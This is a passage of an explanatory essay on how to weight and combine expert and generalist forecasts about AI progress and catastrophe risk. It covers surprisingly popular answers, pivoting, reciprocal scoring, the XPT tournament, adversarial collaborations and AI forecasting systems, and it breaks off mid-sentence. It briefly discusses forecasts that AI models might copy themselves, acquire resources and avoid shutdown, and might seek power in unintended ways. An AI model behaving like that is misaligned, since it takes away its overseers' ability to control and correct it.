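Nobody can score a forecast about AI in 2050 until then, so weights on such questions have to come from something other than past scores. They could be based on people's credentials, how confident they feel, or, less obviously, how well they know what other people believe.

### Credentials and confidence

A job title is little help in predicting what someone will forecast on AI. LEAP's computer scientists and economists gave nearly the same forecasts. Tetlock's political experts were no more accurate inside their speciality than outside it.

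A study of art prices helps explain what credentials can and can't add. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students who had never taken an art course whether each of 90 modern artworks cost more than $30,000. The judgments tracked the real prices to a statistically significant degree for 14 of the professionals but only five of the students.

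The professionals had more information than the students but shared their bias toward low prices. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 artwork expensive. A majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance, because voting amplified the bias. Giving the professionals all the weight would have helped, but most expensive works would still have been put in the wrong category. Similarly, the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks in the XPT were better than the superforecasters' but still much too low.

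Confidence is useful as a weight only if people who are right feel surer than people who are wrong, which is sometimes the case. On the questions where Prelec and colleagues recorded confidence, their results imply that weighting votes by confidence led to about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. But when they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the majority who wrongly said yes were about as confident as the minority who knew the capital is Harrisburg.

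### The surprisingly popular answer

People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also know that most others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Prelec and colleagues use this difference by asking each person whether Philadelphia is the capital and what percentage of others will say yes. They then choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

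The theoretical example has two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but different correct answers. One is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The average predictions follow from the example's numbers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
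| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

For Philadelphia, suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would vote yes if it were the capital and 67% if it were not. People who vote yes think there is a two-thirds chance that it is, so they predict a yes vote of 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67%, or 86%. People who vote no think there is a one-sixth chance, so they predict 71%. Two-thirds of people vote yes, so the average prediction is 81%. The actual yes vote is 67%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. No method that uses only votes and confidence can answer both questions correctly, because those numbers are the same for both.

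This rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 real questions. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes and the rule had fewer chances to overturn the majority. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call an artwork expensive from 50% to about 25%.

All of these questions already had answers that some respondents could know, whereas nobody knows what AI will do in 2040. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can at best find the answer that fits the available evidence, which may be misleading.

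We could apply the rule to LEAP's question about a Millennium Prize Problem by counting a forecast of at least a 50% chance by 2030 as a yes vote. About a quarter of the experts voted yes. If the panel had expected only 15% of its members to vote yes, the surprisingly popular answer would have been yes, even though three-quarters voted no. If it had expected 35%, the answer would have been no. The rule produces only a yes or a no, while most users of AI forecasts want a probability or a quantity.

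### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, apply a similar idea to numerical forecasts. Each person gives a forecast and a guess of the average forecast that everyone else will give. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, is

pivoted forecast = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) = 2f̄ − ḡ

Here f̄ is the average forecast and ḡ is the average guess about the others' forecasts. The method corrects for information that everyone has. A plain average gives it too much weight, because each forecaster counts it again.

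Suppose public information suggests a benchmark score of 50 next year, and each panelist also has some private evidence. The private evidence averages 70, which is also the actual score. If panelists give equal weight to the two sources, their average forecast is 60. When they guess what the other panelists will forecast, their guesses are lower on average, because each expects the others' private evidence to lie somewhere between the public figure and their own. Under Palley and Soll's model, the average guess is 55. The pivot is then 2 × 60 − 55 = 65, which is closer to the actual score than the average forecast is.

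The full correction multiplies the gap between f̄ and ḡ by 1/(pw), where p is the share of panelists with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. An organizer rarely knows either number. The minimal pivot assumes that both are 1, which makes the smallest possible correction. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling that correction, which gives a forecast of 3f̄ − 2ḡ. The table applies the formulas to the same example and to a panel in which only half the members have private evidence.

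| | Everyone has private evidence | Half the panel has it |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 60 | 55 |
| Average guess about the others | 55 | 51.25 |
| Minimal pivot | 65 | 58.75 |
| Neutral pivot | 70 | 62.5 |
| Full correction | 70 | 70 |
| Actual score | 70 | 70 |

Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, the neutral pivot never has a larger expected squared error than the plain average. The guarantee does not hold for any stronger fixed correction.

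Both pivots beat the average on all twelve sets of real judgments tested, but ten of the sets were about calories, grocery prices, biased coins and trivia. Only two were about future events, both from a college basketball tournament, and the games were only a short time away. On those two sets, the neutral pivot lowered the Brier score slightly, from about 0.190 to 0.179 in one round and from 0.188 to 0.186 in the other.

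*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses the same two answers to weight each person separately. This is closer to what an organizer who has no track records to use wants, and it beat the minimal pivot on 11 of Rilling's 12 sets. The neutral pivot did even better on most of them.

Pivoting is less promising for questions about catastrophes. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, it helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. Insiders at an AI company may also all know the same secret, such as the test results of an unreleased model. Rilling's guarantee does not cover that case, because it holds only when informed people have separate pieces of evidence.

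### Do AI forecasters know what others believe?

Both methods assume that informed people know what the less informed believe. This is plausible when the information is about a recent event. In the panel of five whose forecasts of a benchmark score were 5%, 7%, 8%, 10% and 90%, the last person had just read about a much better model. That person would probably realize that the others had not heard the news and guess that their forecasts average 7.5%. If the others each guess 8%, the average guess is 7.9%, and the minimal pivot is 2 × 24% − 7.9%, or about 40%.

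The assumption looks weaker for long-range risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the XPT participants most concerned about AI overestimated how much long-range AI risk others would forecast.

Misjudging other panelists' forecasts can move a pivoted forecast even when nobody has private evidence. Suppose half of a panel gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and the other half gives it 1%, so the average is 5.5%. If the concerned half guesses the average is 8% and the skeptical half correctly guesses 5.5%, the average guess is 6.75%. The minimal pivot then lowers the forecast to 4.25%. If the skeptics instead guess 3%, the two mistakes cancel and the forecast stays at 5.5%. The adjustment therefore depends on which side misjudges the other more, which has nothing to do with the risk.

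A minority can also correctly predict the majority's forecasts and still be wrong about the outcome. People with an eccentric theory of AI usually know that few others share it. If they give high forecasts and correctly guess that everyone else's are low, both methods treat them the same as people who know the outcome in advance.

### Looking for an informed minority in the forecasts alone

Ben Powell, Ville Satopää, Niall MacKay and Philip Tetlock proposed the skew-adjusted extremized mean in 2022. It extremizes the average forecast and also adjusts it for skew. If most forecasts are close together and a few lie far to one side, the method moves the average toward those few, because they may come from people who know something the others don't. It doesn't require asking forecasters about other people.

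Two panels of ten forecasters can both average 15% but need different treatment. In one, five people say 5% and five say 25%. In the other, nine say 10% and one says 60%. Only the second has a long tail on one side, so the method adjusts only its average upward for skew. The size of the adjustment has to be learned from resolved questions, and the method's inventors used questions about geopolitics and general knowledge, not AI.

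On the Millennium Prize question for 2030, the adjustment would have helped if the apparent solution holds up. The experts' median was 20.4%, with quartiles of 10% and 50%. The longer tail is on the high side, because in odds the upper quartile is 3.9 times the median, while the median is only 2.3 times the lower quartile.

But some of the optimism on that question may have come from a broader reading of "substantially assist", which the method can't distinguish from better evidence. The method could also have made the forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial worse, because the virologists gave the highest forecasts and were furthest from the result. Forecasts of catastrophes have a long upper tail almost automatically, whether or not the people in it know anything. If most people say 0.1% and a few say 10%, nobody can be equally far below the majority.

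### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong track records into two groups that don't communicate, and pay them according to how closely they predict the other group's median. The organizers can pay everyone immediately, even if the question will not resolve for a century.

The method relies on each group expecting the other to look for the truth. A forecaster's best guess of the other group's median is then their own best estimate of the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

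Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an answer that none of them worked out carefully. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling, and each would earn the full prize as long as they agree. They would no longer have reason to settle on a lazy answer if they all knew that one of the three always works hard and expected careful work to lead everyone to the same number. The second condition is doubtful for long-range AI risk, because careful people disagree widely about it.

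#### Evidence from short-range questions

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants in June 2021. They forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The errors below are standardized, and lower is better.

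| Prize | Median error of the central forecasts | Median error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

People asked to predict the superforecasters' answers gave central forecasts as accurate as those of people asked to predict the outcome, but their full set of quantiles was slightly, though significantly, less accurate. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages effort, but weak evidence that it would work for questions about AI in 2050, because the forecasts covered less than four weeks and anyone could look up recent data.

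In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many American lives 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September that year.

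The policy rankings may still have been sound, since a forecaster can know which measures work best while misjudging the size of an epidemic. But two independent teams can agree closely and make the same large error, so agreement between experts and generalists on AI doesn't show that either group is right.

#### The incentive to conform

Someone who expects the other group to be wrong earns more by predicting its mistake. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If a forecaster's own estimate is t, the expected median of the others is m, and the weights on truth and prize are α and π, the best forecast to submit is

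submitted forecast = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

If a prize rewards matching the superforecasters, an AI expert who believes an event has a 30% chance but expects superforecasters to say 5% would submit 5% if they cared only about the prize, and 17.5% if they cared equally about the prize and reporting their own belief. On the XPT's MMLU question, such a prize would have rewarded the experts for being less accurate.

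Karger and colleagues reply that people with good records have no reason to expect bias from one another, and that large teams spread information. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works for obscure articles, but not for confidential results inside an AI company or for an argument that the other side has heard and rejected.

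The pressure to conform seems to have been mild in the COVID-19 study. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterward, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at about 15%. But these forecasters were predicting the forecasts of people much like themselves. Experts who have to predict the forecasts of skeptical generalists might report forecasts much further from their own beliefs.

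### Predicting other people's views on AI risk

The XPT also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not establish that the lower estimates are more reliable, although people who are good at such predictions may also be better at short-range forecasting.

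But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes anyone with a typical view look perceptive. Suppose seven of ten participants put a risk at 1%, three put it at 10%, and all ten guess that the median matches their own view. The seven would be right about the median even if the true risk were 10%. The overestimates by the XPT's most concerned participants fit this explanation. They show that those participants misjudged their colleagues' views, but not whether they also misjudged AI.

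The median also depends on who takes part. Many of the XPT's experts dropped out. If more had stayed, the median could have been higher, and the same predictions might have earned different scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes measures of this kind as a supplement to accuracy scores, but long-range forecasts of AI risk have no accuracy scores yet.

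### When a share of the panel looks like a probability

LEAP's organizers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the closest match in December 2030. For rapid progress, the average expert answered 23% and the average superforecaster answered 14%. These figures are forecasts of panelists' opinions, but readers can easily mistake them for probabilities that rapid progress will occur.

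The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the experts' 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the closest of the three scenarios may still be a poor match for what happens, and that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The institute accepted the criticism and revised its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

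Let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who will choose it if it isn't. The expected share is

expected share = pa + (1 − p)b

Four forecasters with very different views can all arrive at 23%:

| Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
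|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The first forecaster is sure that progress will not be rapid but expects some panelists to say it was. The last thinks rapid progress is fairly likely but expects half the panel to say it was not. Only the third also gives rapid progress a 23% probability. Even that forecaster might have answered 0%, because the question did not specify an average and the most likely result is that no panelist chooses "rapid".

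LEAP's question about AGI avoids part of this problem. Whether a majority of the panel will agree has a yes-or-no answer, so forecasters can give a probability. But the answer still depends on the panel's opinion, so someone who is sure that AGI will exist by 2035, but also sure that most panelists will dispute it until 2040, should give a probability near zero for 2035.

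## Letting experts and generalists work on a question together

Discussion can improve individual forecasts before a formula pools them. An expert may tell the generalists about a model they have not heard of, and a generalist may point out that the experts' scenario needs several unlikely things to happen in a row. The XPT tested this in 2022 on the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe, the subject on which the two groups disagreed most.

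### The XPT's four stages

The participants first gave their forecasts and reasons individually. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage, the organizers mixed the two groups in new teams, and in the fourth, the participants saw other teams' work. Starting alone gives organizers a record of what people thought before anyone influenced them.

The organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasion. According to Hadshar, they gave prizes for good explanations because they wanted participants to make other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, so participants earned more by correctly predicting what the experts and superforecasters would say. Participants therefore had little financial reason to change their own minds about 2100. A superforecaster who correctly predicted that AI experts would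 say 3% could collect the reward and still put the risk at 0.4%.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the final medians of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts for the risk from AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
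|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

(In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, at one point gave 6% and 1% as the medians for extinction from AI. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause, and the 6% comes from all the tournament's experts.)

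The tournament had produced more than five million words of argument, but the discussion had hardly narrowed the gap. On the questions that divided participants most, including extinction from AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The organizers had expected forecasts to converge, according to Morris, who wrote about the tournament's lessons with the institute.

The smallest numbers in the table are not very reliable. Morris notes that people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then overestimate its probability. The wording of the question also affects the estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute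 replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between the groups.

Some generalists outside the tournament were less skeptical than its superforecasters. For similar questions about 2100, Hadshar quotes Metaculus forecasts of 4% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 1.9% for extinction. Both fall between the two groups' medians.

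The groups also agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. When the organizers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why argument changed so few minds

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. The same participant saw the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made both sides stubborn. These are the recollections of only a few volunteers, but they are consistent with the high dropout rate among the experts.

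If the format was the main obstacle, longer and closer contact should have produced more agreement. The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 skeptics. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

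Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The results show what happens when committed people from both sides have time to talk, but not what typical experts or superforecasters think, because the organizers chose people for their opinions.

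Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

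Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. A lack of time is harder to rule out. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100, but nobody has tried it. The two groups also started out disagreeing by a factor of 250, so their members were probably harder to persuade than a typical expert or superforecaster.

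Researchers in other fields report more movement in beliefs, but rarely a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their adversarial collaborations had shifted their own beliefs or their opponents'. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for questions that would change minds

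Much of the 2023 project was a search for cruxes, which are questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. The answer to a good crux is uncertain now and important to the forecaster.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. Some development has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. It would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened, and its absence would raise her estimate to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates must average out to the one she holds now:

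0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Her expected Brier score on the catastrophe question is 0.188 today and would fall to 0.179 once she knew the answer, an improvement of about 5%. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by 100%. By the researchers' measure, at least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

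One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

That figure depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. According to Karger, the skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This tenfold rise would close less than one point of a 25-point gap. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would change much more, falling from 250 to 30 even if the concerned group went up to 30% at the same time. The question explains so little mainly because the skeptics were almost sure the answer would be no.

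The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their estimates. For the concerned participants, the most useful questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A long war between major powers would also have changed their estimates, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments did not persuade them. Near-term economic effects and progress in most AI capabilities, the subjects of many AI forecasts, would have done little to change either group's estimates.

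The XPT had a similar problem. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of its short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict. When both groups expect the same thing in 2030, seeing it happen does not favor either group's view of the risks.

### Timing and general outlook

Much of the disagreement concerns what will happen after powerful AI arrives, and how quickly. In the 2023 project, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

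The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Some of this agreement comes from using a broader definition of a bad outcome, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction. Still, skeptics who seem to consider AI safe may just expect the danger to come later.

A survey after the XPT points the same way. Hadshar reports how the median estimates of extinction changed when respondents assumed that AGI would exist by 2070:

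| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption (AI only) | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Part of the gap therefore comes from different views on when AGI will arrive, but more comes from different views on how long a disaster would take to follow. The survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament did, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the other two.

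The participants in the 2023 project also started from different views of the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of AI-risk debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In those terms, the participants disagreed less about facts they could check by 2030 than about cause and effect after that.

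The XPT offers some support for a difference in general outlook, because people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. But differences in how people use small probabilities could produce the same pattern. Someone who rarely goes below 1% will look more worried about every risk than someone comfortable with 0.001%. Explanations based on personality have even less support. Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether the skeptics were more conscientious, since they met more deadlines, and early readers suggested that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but neither idea has been properly tested.

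### Short-run accuracy and views on catastrophe

Argument did not settle the matter, and track records have not helped so far, because the most accurate forecasters don't have distinctive views about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

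This result could hide a real relationship, because luck strongly affects scores on so few questions. Luck shrinks a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If it were 20%, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only about 0.18. Going by the dropout rates, about 110 people finished the tournament, and with that many a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant. The finding is therefore good evidence against a very strong link between accuracy and either high or low risk estimates, but not against a moderate one.

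The experts' better performance on the AI questions is not enough reason to trust them about extinction, because a forecaster can be right about the pace of progress and wrong about its consequences. The 2023 participants disagreed about extinction even though they disagreed little about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, by their own reasoning. If someone who shares the median superforecaster's conditional views now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, their estimate of extinction by 2100 should rise from about 0.2% to about 1%.

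The XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These questions will test forecasts made up to eight years ahead, so they are closer to the problem of forecasting 2100 than most of the questions scored so far.

### Dividing the work

Experts and generalists can contribute to the same forecast even if they disagree. Experts can list the ways an outcome could happen, break each one into steps, and estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. Generalists can supply base rates and check whether the total probability is believable.

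Hadshar quotes an estimate of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, causing more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build sufficiently advanced systems, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to do so. He then gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than superficially attractive but unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some of the systems in use would cause damage on that scale. Together, the four steps give

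0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%

A reviewer who halved the probability of every step would get 0.8% instead of 13.5%, a sixteenfold difference. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the total without disagreeing much about any step. Listing the steps also shows them where to look for evidence, which the totals alone don't.

A chain of steps leaves out any route to disaster that nobody listed, which makes the total probability too low. It can also make the total too high, because each step may sound plausible once the previous ones are accepted. Someone who did not write the chain can more easily notice either mistake, and the superforecasters' distrust of long arguments helps.

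The institute's survey on AI and biological risk, whose experts came from biology and biosecurity, also used conditional estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired certain capabilities. With both estimates, a generalist can question the base rate while keeping the fivefold effect of AI, or the reverse. If the historical record suggested a base rate of 0.1%, for example, the same fivefold effect would give 0.5%.

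In Active Site's laboratory trial, superforecasters predicted the success rate without AI much more accurately than virologists did, which gives some support for leaving base rates to generalists.

Somebody also has to estimate when the AI capabilities will arrive. If q is the chance that they exist in a given year, the overall risk is

q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × 0.3%

With q at 10% the risk is 0.42%, and with q at 90% it is 1.38%. The survey's participants predicted that AI would rival top virologists on a troubleshooting test years later than it did. If the test is a fair guide to the capabilities in question, a panel that set q at 10% instead of 90% would have estimated the risk about three times too low, however good its other estimates were. Neither biologists nor generalists are the obvious people to choose q. Forecasts from machine-learning researchers and trend lines have also underestimated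 the speed of progress, but they are at least based on the right evidence.

This kind of check doesn't require a full tournament. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, had six experts and five superforecasters review a report on AI and biological risk. Reviewing a finished estimate takes little effort, but reviewers who see the author's number first will probably stay close to it. Asking them for their own numbers before they read the draft would reduce that problem.

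### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are two standard ways to organize a shorter exchange. *The Delphi Method* recommends recruiting 5 to 20 experts from varied places and institutions, giving them the same forecasting tasks and collecting their individual forecasts. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the forecasts and reasons. The experts revise their forecasts, and the process repeats until the forecasts settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others.

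IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants research the question and give a private estimate. They then compare answers, discuss them directly and give a second private estimate, and the organizers pool the results. Participants don't have to reach a consensus, which matters for questions like the risk of human extinction from AI, where months of discussion did not produce one.

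Direct conversation can also show that people are interpreting a question differently. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, some panelists read "substantially assist" more broadly than others. Panelists in an IDEA discussion would probably notice this within a few minutes, whereas a Delphi summary might show only that some forecasts were high and others low.

#### Does discussion help accuracy?

Discussion does spread information, which is probably why extremizing did little for superforecasters who had worked in teams.

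Errors can also persist after discussion. The XPT's participants had months to talk and still expected far too little progress on AI benchmarks, and the teams in the COVID-19 policy study forecast far too few deaths.

Talking can even make a panel's average worse while making every member better. Suppose that 12 forecasters each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two people's errors. Discussion cuts each person's variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.6 among people who have talked to each other. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the arrangement matters:

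| Arrangement | Error variance of one member | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| One group of 12 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Four separate groups of three | 0.70 | 0.29 |

When everyone discusses a question in one large group, individual forecasts improve, but their errors become more correlated, which hurts the combined forecast more than the improvement helps it. Small groups that don't communicate with one another keep most of the benefit of discussion because they talk themselves into different mistakes.

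The calculation changes if everyone starts with the same bias, as often seems to happen on AI questions. If all 12 forecasts are too low by one unit, the mean squared error is 1.36 without discussion and 1.44 with one large group. If discussion reduced the shared bias by 5%, the large group would have the lower error. One person who has read about a new model and tells the others could easily reduce the bias that much, which no averaging formula could do. A confident member with a bad argument could just as easily increase it.

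On a question about AI capabilities, each small group should include someone who follows the latest results closely. Organizers should save the private estimates members make before the discussion. Once the question resolves, they can score the estimates from before and after the discussion to find out whether talking helped.

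## Adding AI forecasting systems to the panel

An organizer can now add AI forecasting systems to a panel of experts and generalists. These systems are language models, usually with search and other tools, that give probabilities for the panel's questions. On short-range questions, the best of them are about as accurate as top human generalists and cost far less. They may help much less on questions about AI, where their forecasts of progress, like people's, have been too low.

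### How a system produces a forecast

*AIA Forecaster* describes the investment firm Bridgewater's own system. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately, searching as many times as they need, and each gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, then looks for points on which the ten disagree, such as the right base rate, and runs more searches to settle them. If it reports high confidence in a correction, its forecast replaces the average of the ten. Finally, the system extremizes the result by raising the odds to the power of 1.73, because language models' forecasts tend to stay too close to 50%. For example, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%.

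The table shows the Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten copies | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with extremizing | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Without extremizing, the system would have been slightly behind the superforecasters. When the researchers extremized the superforecasters' median too, the system stayed ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. The supervisor helped only because it could search. A model that only read the ten forecasts and tried to produce a better one scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

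Many of these questions already had answers when the system forecast them, so its searches could have turned up the outcome. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information, and removing every suspicious result barely changed the score. They also tested the system on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open. It scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than always answering 50%. The market prices scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system was better than the market.

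### Comparisons with top human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

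The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update as a team. It also suggests that the AI systems may have copied market prices. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

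Copying alone is unlikely to explain the top system's score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of ForecastBench forecasts with market prices on the day the forecasts were due and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the prices. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the older prices, appeared clearly more accurate. A forecaster who just copied the price could at best match it. However, neither result is significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

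Metaculus's contests have fresh human forecasts and let the people talk to one another, which deals with much of Good Judgment's objection. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

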